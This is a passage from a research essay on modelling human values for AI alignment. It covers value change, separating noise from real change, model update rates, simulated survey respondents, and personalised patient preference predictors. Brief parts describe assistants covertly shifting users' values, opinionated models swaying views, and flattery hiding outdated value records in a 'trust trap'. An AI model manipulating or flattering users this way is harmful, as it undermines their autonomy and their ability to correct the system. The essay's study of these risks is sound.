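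According to *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, AI systems could go wrong by causing illegitimate changes to people's values or by preventing legitimate ones. For example, Clara might think honesty means never knowingly saying anything false, and later decide it also rules out misleading people with true statements. An assistant that kept serving her original idea of honesty would hinder a change she has good reason to make. People also meet situations for which they have no values yet, so protecting them from all change would be impossible.

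The test gives sensible results for Marta's evenings. Her new hobby, whether gaming or music, is legitimate if the assistant tells her what it is doing and she can stop at any point, but not if the assistant hides its purpose. The Russian is harder to classify. Nobody manipulated him into losing his ideals, but he didn't direct the change either, and he had tried to guard against it. Becoming a parent is also a hard case, because people can choose it freely but can't stop halfway. So is upbringing, because small children direct very little of it, yet nobody thinks all of it is illegitimate.

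Even when the test clearly finds a change in values legitimate, it shows only that the later values count, not how much weight they should have against the earlier ones. The test also relies on a fixed standard, that people should control how their values develop. Someone who believes that children should take their values from their elders may reject this standard, and someone who once accepted it may stop caring about it. Still, the standard is much less demanding than a complete theory of the good life, because people who disagree about jazz can agree that nobody should use drugs to change another person's mind about it.

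Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think the problem comes from treating preferences as basic. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and a preference ranking leaves these out, as it did for the woman who gave up running. The Russian may have concluded that the peasants would be better off under some other arrangement, or he may have grown fond of being rich. His wife would surely want to know which before deciding whether to keep her promise. But if he has just grown fond of being rich, his reasons alone don't show whether his old or new concerns should count.

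Their alternative is for AI systems to follow standards suited to their social roles, such as the role of a good assistant, and for the people affected to negotiate those standards. A good assistant might remind Alice of her earlier instruction, ask whether she still wants to follow it, and order the food if she says no. This is reasonable, and the assistant doesn't need to know which Alice is right. For the same reason, the builder of a model can't learn from it whether the meal is good for her. It also moves the need for a fixed standard to the negotiation. The people who agree on a role may change too, perhaps under the influence of the assistants they are regulating, and although they can renegotiate, they need some prior idea of what makes an agreement fair.

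*Constructive Alignment* combines a target with limits on how a system may pursue it. The target is a person's true experienced well-being over time, which includes both objective flourishing and satisfied preferences. The system can only estimate it, and five constraints restrict what it may do in the attempt:

- It must not create too much conflict between the person's immediate wants and their longer-term commitments.
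- The person must be able to endorse the whole course of events by the values they have at the end.
- It must not change their preferences too much or too fast, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline.
- It must not make their factual beliefs less accurate.
- The less certain it is about what they want, the more it should keep their options open.

Several of these bring back earlier problems. The endorsement constraint relies on Marta's final values. By those values, influencing her scored 12 and leaving her alone scored 10, so the constraint would not protect her from the game. The limit on influence would protect her, but it measures only how far her values move. If the orchestra would change them as much as the game, the limit must allow both or forbid both. The result also depends on the baseline. For most systems it might be minimal intervention, but the paper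 suggests that for an educational system it could be a human tutor, who changes pupils a great deal. The paper also accepts that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone is already heading for harm, as with an addiction. Deciding what counts as harm, like defining the target itself, requires the standard of well-being that the builder was trying to find.

The constraint on factual beliefs depends least on a view of what is good for people. It requires only that a system not leave someone more mistaken than before, and the paper explicitly excludes moral disagreement from it. If the middle-aged Russian believed a false rumour that the peasants planned to burn the estate, his wife could correct him and see whether he still wanted to keep it. If he did, she would still have to decide whether his earlier or his current values should count.

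## Telling real change from noise and updating the model

Unlike the Russian's wife, who knew that her husband had changed, a model builder usually has only two sets of answers that don't match. Suppose Marta said last year that she preferred more time with friends to a higher salary, and this year she says the opposite. Her values may have changed, in which case a model based on last year's answer now gives her bad advice. But she may instead have been tired, misread the question, or never had a settled view.

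A model of human values will eventually be wrong if nobody updates it, because people and their circumstances change. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* gives the example of growing concern about the environment, which may require a system to give sustainability more weight. But it also warns that short-term compromises are common. An employee who values honesty may keep something from a client during a negotiation because her manager tells her to. A system that updated on this one act would wrongly record that she now cares less about honesty.

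Survey answers have similar problems. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite sixty years of research in which people answer questions without holding an opinion, construct preferences on the spot and read the same question in different ways. They argue that this happens often with judgements about values. A builder therefore needs to know how much answers vary over a period too short for values to change much.

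### Answers that change within days

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured this by asking people to decide which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add and any convictions for violent crime. Each session contained 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes, and sessions were usually about two days apart. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, and 132 of those completed all five.

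Six comparisons came up twice in every session. In one, the first patient was obese, didn't drink, and had no children or criminal convictions. The second was of normal weight and had three children, one drink a day and two convictions. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the positions of the patients so that people wouldn't remember their earlier answers.

On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when nearly all the facts favoured the same patient. People who took more facts into account changed their answers more often. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) had reported similar rates of 10% to 18% for controversial cases in smaller samples.

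The team also looked for changes in how each person decided. They fitted a separate decision rule to each person's answers in each session, applied the rules to 10,000 random comparisons, and measured how much the rules agreed beyond chance. Agreement was lower between sessions further apart, though the correlation was only −0.12. Some disagreement was inevitable because 60 answers give only a rough estimate of eight weights. But this estimation error should be no larger after a week than after two days, so the decline in agreement over time is better evidence of real change than the disagreement itself.

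Keswani and colleagues then divided people at the median on both measures.

| | Stable rule | Unstable rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable answers** | 147 people, who relied more and more on the fact that mattered most to them | 49 people, who did the same but began by using more facts |
| **Unstable answers** | 55 people, who used many facts throughout and weighted them in much the same way | 153 people, who used the most facts and kept changing their weights |

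The dividing line was the median, so about half of the participants were bound to count as unstable on each measure. The groups are more useful for showing the different ways people changed.

Even these patterns are hard to interpret. If people came to rely on a single fact because they were getting tired, their earlier answers are a better guide, but if they had worked out what they thought, the later answers are better. The 153 people with unstable answers and rules answered faster than the 55 and may have been careless, or they may have been considering each case afresh. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations and that researchers also need to know people's reasons. That seems right, although people's accounts of their reasons are imperfect too. In this study, those with the steadiest answers used few facts but reported that more facts mattered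 than they had used.

Instability made people harder to predict. Models trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both ways than for people who were stable in both. A language model trained on everyone's answers had a gap of 5 points, but it made more mistakes about every group. For the most unstable group, a personal model trained on one session usually got worse as more questions passed, with a clear rise in error for three of the four sessions tested. Purely random answers would make predictions bad from the start but not steadily worse, so something about these people's decisions was probably drifting within days, though it could have been their patience rather than their values.

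The participants were not doctors, the patients were imaginary, and the study lasted less than two weeks for most people. Few people's values are likely to have changed in that time, so the study is useful for estimating how much answers vary when values are mostly stable, but it cannot show how moral views develop over years.

### How much a changed answer shows

Suppose 5% of people reverse their view on a question in a year, and each answer differs from the person's real view 6% of the time if the question is easy and 20% if it is hard, the rates in the kidney study. Marta's answer this year differs from last year's. The table shows the probability that her view has really changed.

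| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance that two answers differ with no real change** | 11% | 32% |
| **Chance of real change after one different answer** | 29% | 10% |
| **Chance of real change if she answered twice each year, the same way both times** | 87% | 30% |

A single changed answer is weak evidence of real change even on the easy question, because real change is rare and slips are fairly common. Asking twice at each date makes the evidence much stronger, provided she doesn't remember and repeat her first answer. On the hard question, real change is still less likely than not even with four answers.

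Noise can also look like other kinds of inconsistency. Economists sometimes find that people favour the safer of two options when choosing between them but not when valuing each one. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) calculates that people with stable preferences and noisy answers could produce a large share of the possible combinations of results. But noise alone can't explain the results of some experiments, and richer data allow a proper test. A builder shouldn't assume that every inconsistency is noise, or that every one is a real change.

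### How fast to update

A simple way to update a model is to mix the old estimate with the new answer:

new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × new answer

If *a* is 0.1, the new answer gets a tenth of the weight. If *a* is 1, the builder discards the old estimate each time. A smaller *a* averages out more noise, but the estimate falls further behind when the person really changes.

Both effects are easy to calculate. Suppose Marta's true value rises by 0.1 every period, and her answers vary around it with a variance of 1. Let L be the average amount by which the estimate trails her true value. Before each update the gap has grown to L + 0.1, and the update leaves a fraction 1 − a of it. In the long run the gap stops growing, so

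L = (1 − a)(L + 0.1), which gives L = (1 − a) × 0.1 / a

Now let V be the variance that noise causes in the estimate. Each update keeps (1 − a)² of the old variance and adds a² from the new answer, so

V = (1 − a)²V + a², which gives V = a / (2 − a)

The mean squared error is L² + V.

| Weight on the new answer (*a*) | Lag (L) | Variance from noise (V) | Error with drift | Error without drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
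| **0.1** | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| **0.3** | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| **0.5** | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| **1** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With this much drift, the best of these rates is 0.3. If Marta isn't changing, the slowest rate is best, and 0.3 gives more than three times as much error as 0.1. The best rate therefore depends on how fast she is changing, which the builder doesn't know.

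In this example, updating too slowly when she is changing adds 0.63 to the error, while updating too fast when she isn't adds only 0.12, so a builder who thinks both cases equally likely should set *a* to 0.3. The builder can also use the average miss to tell the two cases apart. With *a* at 0.1, her answers will exceed the old estimate by an average of 1.0 if her value is drifting, and by 0 if it isn't. After ten periods, the average miss will usually be within about 0.3 of one of these figures, though that takes a decade if each period is a year.

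Small updates are too slow after a sudden change. If Marta's interest in seeing friends jumps from 4 to 8 after her husband dies, three updates that each give the new answer a weight of 0.1 raise the estimate only to about 5.1. The builder should give new answers much more weight for a while after such an event.

### Simulated people in place of new surveys

More answers in each period would reduce the noise without increasing the lag, but surveys are expensive and people get tired of them. Some researchers have therefore tried using language models as stand-ins for respondents. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested this with a long-running Dutch survey in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* They gave models background facts about each of 500 people and, in most versions, material from that person's answers before 2023. They then asked the models to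 predict each person's 2023 answers.

A model with no personal information matched 48% of the answers, and the simulated people matched between 49% and 54%. The simulated people reproduced the overall spread of answers in the population much better, especially on family, politics and religion. They did worst on questions where people differ widely and for people with unusual answers, which is where a personal model would be most useful.

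*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Using a German panel survey, it found that firms could build simulated customers from data they already hold, with accuracy of the same order as simulations built from specially collected interviews. This may be good enough for market research. But a builder who wants to know whether Marta has changed needs newer information about her than her last survey, and a simulation based on her old answers can't supply it, however accurately it reproduces them.

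Researchers also cannot study how values develop by letting simulated people talk to one another. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) created 1,238 personas from real respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. Three language models played the personas in 3,895 conversations on subjects such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age. Another language model labelled the values each persona expressed.

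Only 1.9% to 6.4% of the personas drifted from where they began, depending on the model. This resembles the stability of values in real adults, but on the strict test, fewer than half of the personas had expressed their assigned values in their first two conversations. The share with moderate values in both areas the study measured also fell, from 20% as assigned to between 7% and 13% by the end. Removing the personas' demographic details helped two of the models considerably, so better methods may fix part of the problem. Atif and colleagues don't claim that the conversations show how real people's values change, so for now a builder still has to ask real people.

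### When the model's advice shapes its data

Suppose Marta's assistant has recorded that family matters most to her, so it keeps suggesting family visits. She follows many of the suggestions, and her diary fills up with visits. When the builder updates the model from the diary, the new data seem to confirm that family matters most. Marta may have grown more interested in her work during this time, but she has had little chance to show it.

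This can greatly increase the error in the updating formula's estimates. Suppose two-thirds of each new answer reflects the model's last estimate and one-third reflects Marta's true value, with the same noise as before. With *a* at 0.3, each update closes only a tenth of the gap, so the lag rises from 0.23 to 0.90. Each update still takes in 0.3 of the noise, and the mean squared error rises from 0.23 to 1.28. Lowering *a* to 0.1 with unbiased answers would cause the same lag but a smaller error, because less noise would get in. The problem is also harder to notice, because the estimate is wrong by an average of 1.0 before each update, but her answers differ from the estimate by an average of only 0.33.

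In that example, the advice affects Marta's behaviour but not her values. Advice might change her values as well. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind cite a randomised experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. They simulated what might happen if everyone had a personal assistant that affected them this way.

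Their simulation has 1,000 people, each with an assistant, and usually runs for 10,000 steps. A list of 60 numbers represents each person's values, and another list represents the values that would serve them best in current conditions. Those conditions drift slowly or change suddenly. People adjust to them through experience, but they also explore at random, copy their neighbours and move towards the values their assistant has on record. The assistant updates its record with the same mixing formula as above. The researchers varied how strongly the assistant influences people, how fast it updates its record, how much neighbours influence each other, how fast people learn from experience and how large the sudden changes are.

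The pull made people slower to adapt whenever conditions kept drifting. For one person and a steady drift, the researchers derive a formula for how far that person falls behind. It implies that an assistant multiplies the person's lag by

1 + pull ÷ updating rate

When the pull and the assistant's updating rate are both 0.1, the person lags twice as far behind as someone with no assistant. If the pull rises to 0.5 and the updating rate stays at 0.1, the lag is six times that of someone with no assistant. Raising the updating rate to 0.5 as well brings it back to double. After a sudden change, recovery became much slower when the pull was above 0.25 and the updating rate was below 0.1. In one run with an extreme change, people under a strong pull stayed stuck with outdated values and kept using their assistants.

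People kept using their assistants because the record still matched their values fairly well. In the formula for steady drift, the gap between a person and the assistant's record doesn't depend on the strength of the pull. The person and the record can both be far behind while each seems to confirm the other. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap" and show that flattery makes it worse by hiding any remaining gap.

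The simulation can't show how likely any of this is. It assumes the strength of the pull, gives everyone the same kind of assistant, and includes no births or deaths. The direction of the main result was predictable because the assistant can only draw people towards their past, but the simulation does show when the effect becomes large. More fundamentally, it treats every change in conditions as one that people ought to follow. The researchers acknowledge that if society were abandoning human rights, attachment to older values might protect people.

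They also tried weakening the pull whenever a person's values no longer suited the conditions. This helped, but unless the assistant also updated faster, its record stayed near the old values and later drew the person back to them. Outside a simulation, this remedy, unlike faster updating, would require a way to measure which values suit the conditions, and that depends on the standard of well-being.

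### A procedure for updating

These results suggest that the builder should repeat a fixed set of questions, including some easy ones, in the same words at each survey. Each question should be asked twice per session, in a different order the second time. The differences within a session measure noise, and the builder can compare them with the differences between years. It also helps to ask Marta for her reasons and, as with the hay fever tablet, to ask separately what she believes about the options.

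The builder can use the remaining questions to investigate doubts that would affect the advice. Software can choose these questions based on her earlier answers, but *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that how well this works depends on how much variation the software assumes in her answers. If it assumes she never makes mistakes, one careless answer could settle a point permanently.

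A yearly survey of broad values seems a reasonable start, with shorter, more frequent surveys of everyday priorities. The builder can run one version of the model that updates slowly and one that updates quickly, and see which better predicts her next answers. The builder should also survey her immediately after events such as a bereavement, a birth, a divorce, the loss of a job, a disabling illness or a move abroad, and repeat the survey some months later. The old estimates should stay in place until the repeat survey, because answers given in the first weeks of grief may not last.

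Marta should be able to see and contest the result, and so should anyone she has asked to help her. But her approval alone is a weak check. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI-written answers and then explain their choice. In a fifth of the trials, the page showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and some gave detailed reasons for preferring the answer they had rejected. People probably know their deepest concerns better than their opinion of an unfamiliar paragraph, but Wu cites earlier experiments in which people noticed only a third to a half of such swaps when asked about their moral or political attitudes.

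Marta should therefore answer the questions before she sees what the model predicts. The builder could also tell her that the summary of her values contains a few deliberate errors and ask her to find them. If she misses most of them, her approval of the rest is little evidence that it is accurate. Showing her wrong answers is also risky. In other experiments Wu cites, reversed answers affected people's later choices and even their voting intentions. The builder should correct every error before she leaves.

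The assistant's advice can influence the choices used to update the model, so the builder should record each recommendation and give less weight to choices that merely followed one. Withholding recommendations in some randomly chosen weeks would show what she does without advice.

Between surveys, several signs suggest that a model is out of date:

- Its mistakes mostly go in the same direction.
- It makes more mistakes than her inconsistency within a single session would explain.
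- She gives new answers to questions that used to be easy for her, and repeats them.
- She often rejects its advice for reasons that it doesn't include.
- A version based only on recent answers gives different advice on an important decision.

Continued use doesn't show that the model is current, as the trust trap illustrates. Overall accuracy can also mislead. When Wu trained a model on people's preferences after reversing 10% of them, its accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop that few routine checks would catch.

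## Predicting treatment choices for patients who cannot decide

A builder can keep updating Marta's model only while she can answer questions. If a stroke leaves her unable to decide for herself, other people must choose her treatment based on what she made known beforehand. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, a 2024 paper by the ethicist Brian Earp and colleagues, begins with a 26-year-old woman whose heart stops. Lack of oxygen severely damages her brain, and six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want artificial feeding to continue.

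An *advance directive* is a document in which a person states which treatments they would want or refuse if they became unable to decide. It is a very small model of the person's values, which they write down and doctors apply later. Most people never write one, and those who do often end up in a situation their directive doesn't cover. A computer program that predicts the patient's choice would serve the same purpose.

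Medicine is a useful test for modelling human values because there are few options and because doctors and ethicists broadly agree on a standard, *substituted judgment*, which is to decide as the patient would have decided. Researchers have also asked many patients the same questions more than once.

### How often patients change their minds

Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, found 24 studies with usable figures. In 17 of them, more than 70% of patients' preferences were stable. Refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it, and seriously ill patients were more consistent than older people without a serious illness. The team did not calculate an overall average because the studies defined stability too differently. Some figures are percentages of patients and others are percentages of preferences. A patient who later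 changes two of her ten answers has kept 80% of her preferences, but she would still count among the patients who changed their minds.

*The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer* (Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues, 2019) reports how 104 patients whose doctors expected them to live six months or less chose between prolonging life and being comfortable. At first, 55 preferred a longer life and 49 comfort. A month later, 81% gave the same answer. Across as many as three monthly interviews, 32% changed their answer at least once, in no consistent direction. Only 44 patients were still in the study at three months, so more would probably have changed if the researchers had been able to follow everyone.

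In a Dutch study, researchers visited outpatients with advanced lung, heart or kidney disease four times in a year. Among the 206 patients who completed the study, the proportion willing to accept life-sustaining treatment did not change, but about two-thirds of these patients changed their preferences at least once.

As with Ana's and Cara's ratings of tradition, changes in opposite directions cancelled out. If 20 patients who wanted a ventilator decide against one and 20 others do the reverse, a model of the whole group stays up to date, but 40 individual records are now wrong. A hospital could rely on the group figure to decide how many ventilators to buy, but a doctor could not rely on it to treat one of these patients.

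In *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) reviewed 25 studies with 5,711 patients, all published since 2014. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. They argue that earlier evidence of stability came from questioning people only twice, a short time apart. In the 15 better studies, the share of patients who changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional assessment.

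Murali and colleagues take this as a sign that preferences are highly dynamic and that infrequent surveys miss the changes. But occasional slips would produce the same pattern even if nobody's real preference changed, because every extra question is another chance to slip. The table assumes a yes-or-no question and independent slips.

| Number of assessments | Patients who seem to change, if 10% of answers are slips | If 20% are slips |
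|---|---|---|
| **2** | 18% | 32% |
| **4** | 34% | 59% |
| **7** | 52% | 79% |

The share in the first column rises by an average of 7 points per assessment, about the same as in the review. Slips would have to occur in about 24% of answers to produce the two-thirds found in the Dutch study, slightly more than on the hardest questions in the kidney study.

Random noise cannot explain all of the changes, though, because several studies in the review found changes in a particular direction. Patients who had recently been in hospital tended to change towards wanting to die at home, and in another study patients who misunderstood their prognosis tended to change towards aggressive treatment. The second finding suggests that some changes come from mistaken beliefs, which a doctor could correct. Age and sex did not predict who would change in any of the studies that tested them, so a builder can't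 use them to decide which patients to ask again.

Some broad priorities seem steadier. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, frail older people rated the importance of various goals three times over 24 weeks. For being comfortable, 86% gave stable ratings, compared with only 61% for extending life. Part of this gap exists because nearly everyone considered comfort important. If people had answered at random in the same overall proportions, about 65% would have seemed stable on comfort and 29% on extending life.

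A directive should match the answer the patient would give when doctors use it, and this matters more than whether she ever changed her mind. A patient who answers yes, no, yes and yes has changed her mind twice, but her first answer still matches her last. The 81% from the cancer study is therefore the more useful figure, at least for a directive that is a month old.

Murali and colleagues conclude that planning should prepare patients and families to decide when the time comes, and rely less on recorded wishes. This is good advice for patients who will still be able to take part. The 26-year-old woman's family would have to decide without her, and a record that is probably right may still be better than no record.

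### From relatives' guesses to a predictor

When there is no clear directive, relatives or other *surrogates* usually have to say what the patient would want. An unconscious patient can't confirm their answer, so researchers test surrogates with people who can still speak for themselves. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients said whether they would want treatments such as ventilation in hypothetical situations, and the surrogates separately predicted their answers. In situations involving dementia or other cognitive impairment, studies collected in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* found a median agreement of 71% (range 33% to 100%).

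In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a statistical alternative, the Patient Preference Predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey many people about their background, attitudes and experiences, and the treatment they would want in various situations. A model could then estimate an incapacitated patient's most likely choice from the answers of similar people. Critics objected that even an accurate prediction would not respect the patient, because it would rest on her age or religion rather than her own reasons.

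Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, tried to meet this objection in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). Their proposed predictor, P4, would be a large language model (a program that learns from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next) trained further on material from one person, such as their earlier treatment decisions. With the person's consent, this material could also include emails, medical records, questionnaires and interviews. Doctors and relatives could then use P4 to predict what the patient would probably want.

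Many critics doubted that this would work. People tend to present an edited version of themselves on social media, and they communicate much through tone of voice or gestures. Nathaniel Sharadin pointed out that irrelevant features of a question, such as its politeness, can change a language model's answer. Heidi Mertes argued that it would be simpler to help more people write directives.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, reply that critics should compare the P4 with what patients have now. Surrogates also misjudge people, directives may be many years old, and some patients have nobody to speak for them. They add that decades of effort have not persuaded most people to write directives, and cite a research summary that found no evidence that advance planning makes people's care more likely to match their goals.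 This is a reasonable answer to anyone who demands certainty, but the case for a P4 still depends on how accurate it turns out to be.

Another critic, Marco Annoni, thinks that respecting someone's autonomy means respecting a decision she actually made, not a correct guess about her attitudes. If he is right, a P4 could model Marta's values very well and still lack the authority of a directive. The builder can accept this, since evidence about what is good for Marta is useful even if she never intended it as an instruction.

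### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that a P4 fails whether or not the patient left relevant evidence. If Alice told a friend last month that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed and attached to a machine, her family should read that message. A P4 would only paraphrase it and would lose the date, the context and any sign of whether she was joking. If Alice never wrote anything relevant, the model will fill the gap with patterns from other people's writing. It may also express its guess in her style, which would make the guess more convincing to her family but no more accurate.

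In the most realistic case, the evidence conflicts. Suppose Alice belonged for most of her life to a church that considers withdrawing life support a sin, and she often wrote about this view. Recently she has told a close friend that she has doubts, but she still repeats the old view to her family because she fears their judgement. A model that learns from all her messages will tend to favour the view that appears most often, which she may have given up. Developers could give recent messages more weight, but this doesn't help much when she says different things to different people in the same month.

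Marchegiani proposes a search tool instead. It would find relevant statements in Alice's records and quote them with dates and sources, in one list for treatment and another against. Her family and doctors would interpret them. This would work better in Alice's case, because they could see that her doubts were recent and that she had confided them to a friend. But the tool would also expose more of her private life, and sorting the statements would still require interpretation. In the paper's example, the tool lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as evidence that she may not have wanted life support, but many people who want every chance of survival also register as donors.

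The dilemma is a strong objection to a P4 trained on old emails, but it leaves out evidence that is personal without stating a preference about the case at hand. Suppose Marta answers 60 questions about imaginary treatments. Each time, she accepts a good deal of pain to stay independent, but very little to live longer in a nursing home. She doesn't say in any answer whether she would want surgery that would probably leave her in a nursing home, but her answers together suggest that she would refuse it. A search tool could find the 60 answers, but someone would still have to work out what they imply. A model that did so would be using Marta's own values, and it would be both necessary and helpful.

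NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a system under development in Singapore. The system uses a person's responses to structured scenarios to learn how much longevity, comfort, independence and not burdening others matter to them in different contexts. It also shows which values led to each recommendation.

### What the first tests measured

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland and reached a best accuracy of about 70.6%. According to Earp and colleagues, this is as good as or better than typical estimates for human surrogates. They call the model a prototype resembling a personalized patient preference predictor (P4), though its developers present it as a version of the earlier Patient Preference Predictor. The result is weak evidence about how well a language model trained on one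 person's messages would predict that person's choices.

An accuracy of 70% also means little without a baseline. If 70% of people would refuse a ventilator in some situation, a program that always answers "refuse" is right 70% of the time without using any information about the patient. To show that it has captured Marta's values, a personal model has to predict her choices more accurately than the most common answer does, especially when she disagrees with most people.

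In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 people in four workshops trained a prototype to represent them in planning their future care. The reported agreement with the prototype was 86.7%, which equals 13 out of 15. With so few people, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 60% to 95%. If participants saw the prototype's answer before judging it, their agreement is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance, because people often accept answers they never gave.

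In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng reports that GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, correctly predicted 70.5% of the choices made by 50 simulated patients. In a separate experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten before levelling off. Newer models might do better, but tests on simulated patients cannot show whether real people's choices are regular enough to predict.

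Earp and colleagues put more hope in research that simulated 1,052 people using long interviews. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their own answers, a simulation with that score agrees with them on only 68% of answers (0.85 × 0.80), not 85%. Earp and colleagues at one point compare the 85% directly with the accuracy of surrogates, which makes the simulations look better than they are.

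A more basic limitation is that matching someone's answers today doesn't show what she will want later. Suppose a predictor matches 85% of cancer patients' present answers, and 81% of the patients give the same answer a month later. If the two kinds of error are independent, the predictor will match next month's answers in

0.85 × 0.81 + 0.15 × 0.19 = 72%

of cases. The second term covers patients about whom the predictor was wrong but who then changed their minds. Even a predictor that matched every present answer would reach only 81%. A proper test would therefore question people again after months or years, including some who had become seriously ill in the meantime, and would ask each question twice to separate changes from slips.

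Once a patient has lost the ability to decide, no test can settle whether a prediction of her choice was right. Earp and colleagues point out that she may die without saying what she thought of it. If she recovers, her illness may have changed her so that she no longer wants what she would have wanted before. They therefore recommend testing predictions on people who can still answer, and where possible on people close to losing that ability.

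It is also unclear what should count as a correct answer in these tests. The critic Ben Schwan asked whether a P4 should predict the choice a patient would make or the choice that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues prefer the second. If a woman's terror of needles would have made her refuse an injection, they think doctors shouldn't withhold it from her when she is unconscious. But the usual tests compare predictions with people's stated choices. A P4 that correctly ignored her fear would score lower whenever she refused an injection, so training it to score well would teach it to take the fear into account.

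### Dementia

A patient with dementia, unlike one in a coma, may have many present wishes that could conflict with her earlier ones. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed the case of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student described as one of the happiest people he had known. She enjoyed painting, and read mysteries without following the plot. Dworkin supposed that, years earlier, Margo had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. If she then got pneumonia, antibiotics would probably cure it, but giving them would violate her directive.

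Dworkin distinguishes *experiential interests*, which concern how life feels, from *critical interests*, which concern whether a person's life is good by her own convictions. Margo has an experiential interest in more happy days. But she can no longer form a view about what would make her life as a whole good, so Dworkin thinks her earlier view still determines her critical interests. He concludes that respecting her means following the directive.

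Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, gives priority to the patient as she is now. Dresser doubts that most people have such definite convictions about the shape of their whole lives. People who sign directives may also know little about what dementia is like, and once they have it, they can't reconsider. Dresser thinks Margo's enjoyment of her life gives doctors a strong reason to treat her.

Better information could answer part of Dresser's objection. Before signing, Margo could have spent time with people who had dementia and seen that some of them were content. But suppose she had worked for years as a nurse on a dementia ward, knew how happy she might be, and refused treatment anyway because she didn't want her life to end that way. Her directive would then not be based on a mistake, but it would still conflict with what she now enjoys.

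Margo's case also differs from that of the Russian who lost his socialist ideals. He had come to hold new values that he could defend, while Margo has mostly lost the ability to hold any that compete with her old ones. This supports Dworkin, because she has not replaced her earlier judgement with a better one, but it also supports Dresser, because she can no longer care whether her life fits her earlier convictions. The formula for adolescents, which gives more weight to a person's own attitudes as they mature, would favour Dresser if a model builder reversed it to give those attitudes less weight as dementia progressed. Dworkin could reply that Margo, unlike a small child, has earlier convictions to respect.

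Some interests last through the illness, and many decisions affect only these. A woman may want to be free of pain, see her daughter and listen to music both before and after her diagnosis. If one nursing home offers all three and another offers none, nobody has to choose between her earlier and later selves. A builder should look for options like this first. But antibiotics would give Margo more of the days she now enjoys while preventing the ending she wanted, and none of her lasting interests settles which matters more.

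A P4 trained on what Margo wrote before her illness might predict with 95% confidence that she would refuse the antibiotics. Another system, trained on her smiles, appetite and sleep, might predict with equal confidence that she wants to go on living. Both predictions could be correct, since the systems measure different things. The P4 prioritises her earlier wishes because its designers chose to predict what patients wanted when they last had the capacity to decide. Earp and colleagues say that doctors should also ask about a patient's present attitudes, partly because these may deserve consideration in their own right, but doctors could not tell from a more accurate prediction how much weight to give them.

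### From treatment choices to a whole life

Suppose a P4 predicted Marta's answers to new medical dilemmas better than her relatives and the average answer did, and still matched what she said a year later. This would be good evidence that a rule can represent values she has never put into words, and that in this part of her life those values last long enough for the rule to be useful. It would count against the claim that human values are too implicit or too dependent on context to model at all.

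It would reveal much less about the rest of Marta's life. The four priorities in the Singapore system form six pairs that might need trading off, whereas the 126 aspects of life in the later survey by Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues form 7,875. Doctors also list the options in hospital, but nobody gives Marta a list when she wonders whether to change her career, and some of the careers she might choose would change what she wants. Finally, substituted judgment is the agreed standard for a P4, but there is no agreed standard for judging whether a mother who moves to a dull town for her son's treatment has made her own life better or worse.

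Everyday life is easier to model in one important way because Marta, unlike an unconscious patient, can reject bad advice, explain why and answer again next month. A system that failed in intensive care might therefore still help her plan her week, so poor results from P4s would not show that a broader model must fail.

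## Judging whether a comprehensive model is possible

Some writers argue that no model could ever cover the whole of a person's life, however well it predicts medical choices. Their reasons are that many circumstances matter, concepts change their meaning, people can't put some of their values into words, and what people want is hard to separate from the mistakes they make.

### Too many circumstances

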